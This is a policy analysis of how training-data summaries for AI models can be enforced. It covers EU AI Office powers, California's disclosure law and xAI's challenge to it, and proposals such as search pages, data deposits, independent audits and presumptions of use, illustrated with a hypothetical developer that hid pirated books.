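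None of these searches can find data that the developer withheld. For that, the expert would need a training transcript and a replay check.

### What the AI Office can demand

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the AI Office can request, without a lawsuit, the technical documentation that developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess their compliance. The documentation must include where the data came from, how the developer selected and filtered it, the number of data points, and the computing power used for training. Developers who release their models under open-source licences don't have to keep this documentation unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Fennick used about half that many, so it could avoid this duty by releasing its model under such a licence.

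If the documents are not enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. Neither article explicitly mentions training data. By contrast, the Act gives national authorities full access to the training datasets of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Fennick could argue that the legislators would have granted the same access for general-purpose models if they had wanted to. The AI Office could reply that it can't assess whether a summary is accurate without seeing the data, so the data counts as necessary information.

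A company that gives the AI Office incorrect or misleading information can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This makes a false answer to the Office riskier than a vague one in a public summary. Suppose the Office asked Fennick for the names and sizes of all its public datasets. Fennick would have to name the pirated collection or lie. If it told the truth, the Office would see that the collection made up 2.5 per cent of the public text and that Fennick was entitled to leave its name out of the public summary. The Office might still object that Fennick had broken its separate duty to have a policy for complying with copyright law. But the Office has to keep business secrets confidential, so the novelist might never hear about the list.

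The AI Office sent its first formal letters, titled "Simple request for information", to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia in August 2026, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission sent the copyright questions to developers that had not published a summary or had not answered informal queries, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models also got questions about safety and security. A company that ignores the letter can expect a second request and then a fine.

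So the first requests were mainly about missing summaries. A developer that had published a false summary and replied to emails might not have been asked about copyright. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) describes the AI Office's task as assessing "the conformity of providers' training data summaries with the template", which it can largely do by reading the summaries. The Office has not publicly reported comparing any summary with a developer's data.

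The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers, and companies that build products on other developers' models. Mätzler, whose law firm represents model developers, describes the Office's supervision before August as very cooperative. The whistleblower channel may be the most useful for checking summaries, because an engineer who downloaded the pirated books knows what Fennick left out. Since August 2026, EU rules against retaliation have protected whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act. A complaint from the novelist would contain little beyond her suspicion, but a hundred complaints from authors whose books are all in the same pirated collection could give the Office a reason to ask about it.

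### California and xAI's lawsuit

California's statute names no enforcement agency and sets no penalties. The state's attorney general would probably have to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a general law against unlawful business practices. According to Popular AI, the state's Department of Justice has asked for money to monitor and enforce the disclosures.

Shen and colleagues point out that penalties under that law are at most $2,500 per violation, which is negligible for a large developer unless a court counts every user or every day as a separate violation. People can also sue under the law, but only if they lost money because of the missing disclosure. If a developer trained on an author's books, her losses would usually come from the training rather than from the developer's failure to disclose it. Even if she could sue, a court could order disclosure or the return of her money,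 but could not award her penalties.

The legislature also weakened the statute's wording before passing it. An early version required "a description" of the datasets. After opponents raised concerns about trade secrets and feasibility, a committee changed this to a "high-level summary", and a later amendment allowed general ranges for the number of data points.

xAI sued to overturn the law on 29 December 2025. It made three arguments in *X.AI v. Bonta*, named after the attorney general:

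- **Trade secrets.** A list of datasets is valuable because rivals don't have it. Forcing xAI to publish one would amount to taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. According to Popular AI, xAI later added that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect.
- **Free speech.** The First Amendment restricts laws that compel people to speak, and xAI wants the courts to apply their strictest test. California considers the summaries factual information about a product, which the state can require more easily.
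- **Vagueness.** The law does not make clear how much detail it requires.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while xAI's case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry". xAI had not shown what was special about its own datasets. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), Bernal also wrote that the company had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", although that was not enough for an injunction.

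Accounts differ on which free-speech test the judge applied. Popular AI reports an intermediate test for commercial speech, while *When Courts Become the Regulator* (Loring, 2026) emphasises a more lenient one for purely factual disclosures. The appeals court may have to settle which test applies, and its answer would affect other American transparency laws. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, one judge asked California's lawyer what limits there were on the state's power to demand information. By 28 November the court had not published a decision, and developers still have to publish their summaries.

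*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from CAIDP, a research centre that supports California in the case, argues that the public needs the summaries to judge the safety of AI systems as well. For instance, a developer may claim to have removed material that could help someone make a biological weapon, but nobody can tell whether it did without information about the data.

xAI's trade-secret claim against California depends on how much detail the state demands, according to Sokhansanj (2026) in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published very general summaries without apparent difficulty. If California accepts those, xAI will struggle to show that the law reveals its secrets, but demanding enough detail for outsiders to check the summaries would strengthen xAI's argument. Sokhansanj notes that other laws avoid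 some of this conflict by requiring disclosure to a regulator instead of the public, or by letting companies redact trade secrets.

### Lessons from food labels

Supporters of training-data summaries often compare them to the nutrition labels on food. Shen and colleagues examined how well the American labels are enforced. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples of food and found that 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, nevertheless gave up random checks. Between 1998 and 2008, the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Consumers can't sue under federal law, so enforcement falls mostly to competitors and to lawsuits under state law.

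Competitors have had mixed success challenging each other's claims in court. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over a drink marketed as pomegranate and blueberry juice that contained very little of either. The Supreme Court allowed the case to go ahead in 2014, but a jury later found for Coca-Cola. AI companies might have similar reasons to check each other's training data summaries, for example if a rival denied training on their models' output.

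Food is also much easier to check. An inspector can buy a jar in any shop and send it to a laboratory, whereas a finished model doesn't show what it was trained on. However, there are hundreds of thousands of claims on food packaging and only about 80 published summaries of training data. The AI Office could realistically examine every summary if it had enough specialists. Shen and colleagues doubt that government agencies have many such specialists, since most AI experts work for companies.

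Their most troubling point is that a developer that describes its data in full gives potential plaintiffs the evidence they need for a copyright or privacy lawsuit, so it may be cheaper to break the disclosure law. In Anthropic's settlement, about 7 per cent of the downloaded copies led to a payment, because many were duplicates or did not meet conditions such as timely registration with the US Copyright Office. If the same share of Fennick's million books qualified at $3,000 each, Fennick would owe about $200 million, while the maximum fine for a false summary is €15 million for a company with a turnover of less than €500 million.

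A heavier fine alone might not change this, since Fennick would also have to expect to be caught. Shen and colleagues recommend that lawmakers name one agency to enforce a disclosure law, give it enough money, and make the penalties proportional to the violation. They also advise against requiring disclosures that nobody can verify.

### Letting people search the data

The simplest reform would be for developers to run a search page where a novelist could paste in a few passages and find out whether the book was in the training data. For most rightsholders this would be more useful than a summary. Euronews' *EU Parliament urges new rules to protect creative works from AI training* (2026) reports that the European Parliament wants to go further, with a European register that lists every copyrighted work used in training and shows whether the artist opted out.

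The Allen Institute's search tool OLMoTrace shows that cost is a weak objection to a search page for text. The *Bartz* settlement gave authors something similar, a searchable list of the works that qualified for payment. But Anthropic may still have downloaded a book missing from that list, because the list left out works that did not meet the conditions for payment.

The trade-secret objection is stronger. A rival could estimate how much of a web archive Fennick used by searching for 1,000 random pages from it and counting the hits. If 400 were in the data, Fennick used about 40 per cent of the archive, give or take 3 percentage points. By repeating this for other sources, the rival could work out much of the make-up of Fennick's training data. Fennick could reduce the risk by limiting the number of searches and answering only people who can show that they own the work they search for.

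Fennick would also be answering questions about itself, so it could remove the pirated books from the search page's index and give the novelist a false "no". Shen and colleagues note that verifying such answers requires access to the actual training data.

### Depositing the data with a third party

The law could make false answers harder to give by requiring developers to deposit their training data with an independent body, such as a public agency or a university, which would answer the queries in the developers' place. HathiTrust, a consortium of American libraries, does something similar with scanned books. Readers can search books still under copyright to find the pages on which a phrase appears, but they cannot read those pages.

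Text would be easy to store. Fennick's 8 trillion tokens take up about 32 terabytes, which fits on two large hard drives. Video would take far more space, so the body might store only fingerprints of the video files. The Commission is finishing a study on a registry that would use such fingerprints for a different purpose, to record which works their owners have opted out of training.

A thief could steal several companies' most valuable data from the deposit at once. The body would also need a legal exemption to store the data, which would include millions of pirated books and a lot of personal information. Fennick could leave the books out of its deposit, so the body would still need a commitment from before training and a replay check.

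### Independent auditors

Developers could instead pay an outside firm to check their summaries. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result.

An auditor could check Fennick's data with little work. A random sample of 370 passages, as in the previous section, would almost certainly include one from the pirated books. She could ask Fennick for the licence for each sampled passage from a modern novel. If Fennick had removed the books from the dataset before the audit, she could compare the dataset's size with the log of training steps. The log would show 8 trillion tokens, while the dataset would contain only 7.9 trillion, unless Fennick had altered the log too.

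Companies that choose and pay their own auditors tend to get favourable reports. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required pollution audits. Auditors hired by the factories, as was usual, often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team check some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

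The same rules could apply to auditors of training data. The AI Office could assign them at random and have a second auditor repeat some of the checks. The auditors would still need to sign confidentiality agreements, and few people who have never worked for one of the developers have the necessary skills. A fixed fee would also be harder for a small company to afford than for Google. Shen and colleagues warn against rules that overburden small companies while large ones carry on as before.

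### Presuming that a work was used

Lawmakers could also shift the burden of proof. Under a presumption of use, a court would assume that a developer trained on a work unless the developer proved otherwise. The European Parliament supports this idea. Its resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, which passed in March 2026 by 460 votes to 71 with 88 abstentions, calls existing copyright law insufficient and recommends a supplementary legal framework. The resolution is not binding, and the Commission's written reply does not mention the presumption. The Commission promises only to "explore the need for complementary mechanisms" and to look into strengthening rightsholders' position in enforcement.

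National lawmakers have proposed similar presumptions that would apply under different conditions. Under a bill that French senators introduced in December 2025, a court would presume that a developer used a work as soon as some indication made this plausible. In the United States, the proposed TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records, and a court would presume copying only if the developer failed to comply.

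The main argument for a presumption is that the developer has the records and the author doesn't. A presumption would also reverse the incentive that Shen and colleagues describe, because poor records, which now make a developer harder to sue, would leave it without evidence to defend itself.

The number of innocent developers the rule would burden depends on what triggers it. If a French court accepted a positive membership test as an indication, the publisher with 10,000 books from the earlier example would have 10 valid claims, and the developer would have to refute 99 mistaken ones. With a well-organised dataset, refuting each one would take a search of a few seconds, plus the lawyers' time. The American trigger would avoid most of this work because a developer that hands over its records is not presumed to have copied anything, but a copyright owner would still have to search those records.

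Developers object that they can't prove they did not train on a particular book. Thudi and colleagues' argument about forged records supports them in theory, but a court would not need certainty. It could accept a commitment to the dataset made before training, a search that finds no trace of the book, and a replay of a few segments of training. A developer that finished training before a law requiring such proof came into force would find this evidence much harder to produce, especially if it had not saved enough checkpoints.

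In *The Battle for Data*, Biga (2026) argues against the presumption on economic grounds, grouping it with compulsory licensing as a major barrier to obtaining data. Biga, an economist at Krakow University of Economics, defends the EU's present opt-out system, which he estimates would preserve €942 billion of additional economic output by 2035 compared with a system that required permission for every work. Meta, the defendant in *Kadrey*, paid for the research. The estimate has little bearing on the presumption, because a rule about evidence does not require anyone to get a licence. A developer that respected opt-outs could admit to using a work and rely on the exception in the law.

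Fennick could not do that, because the exception covers only works to which the developer had lawful access. If the novelist sued in a country with a presumption like the French one, she could point out that her book is in a well-known pirated collection and that Fennick's summary lists "fiction and non-fiction in several languages" among its public datasets. The judge would decide whether that makes it plausible that Fennick used her book. If so, Fennick would have to admit using it, pay her to settle, or risk presenting a forged record to a court.
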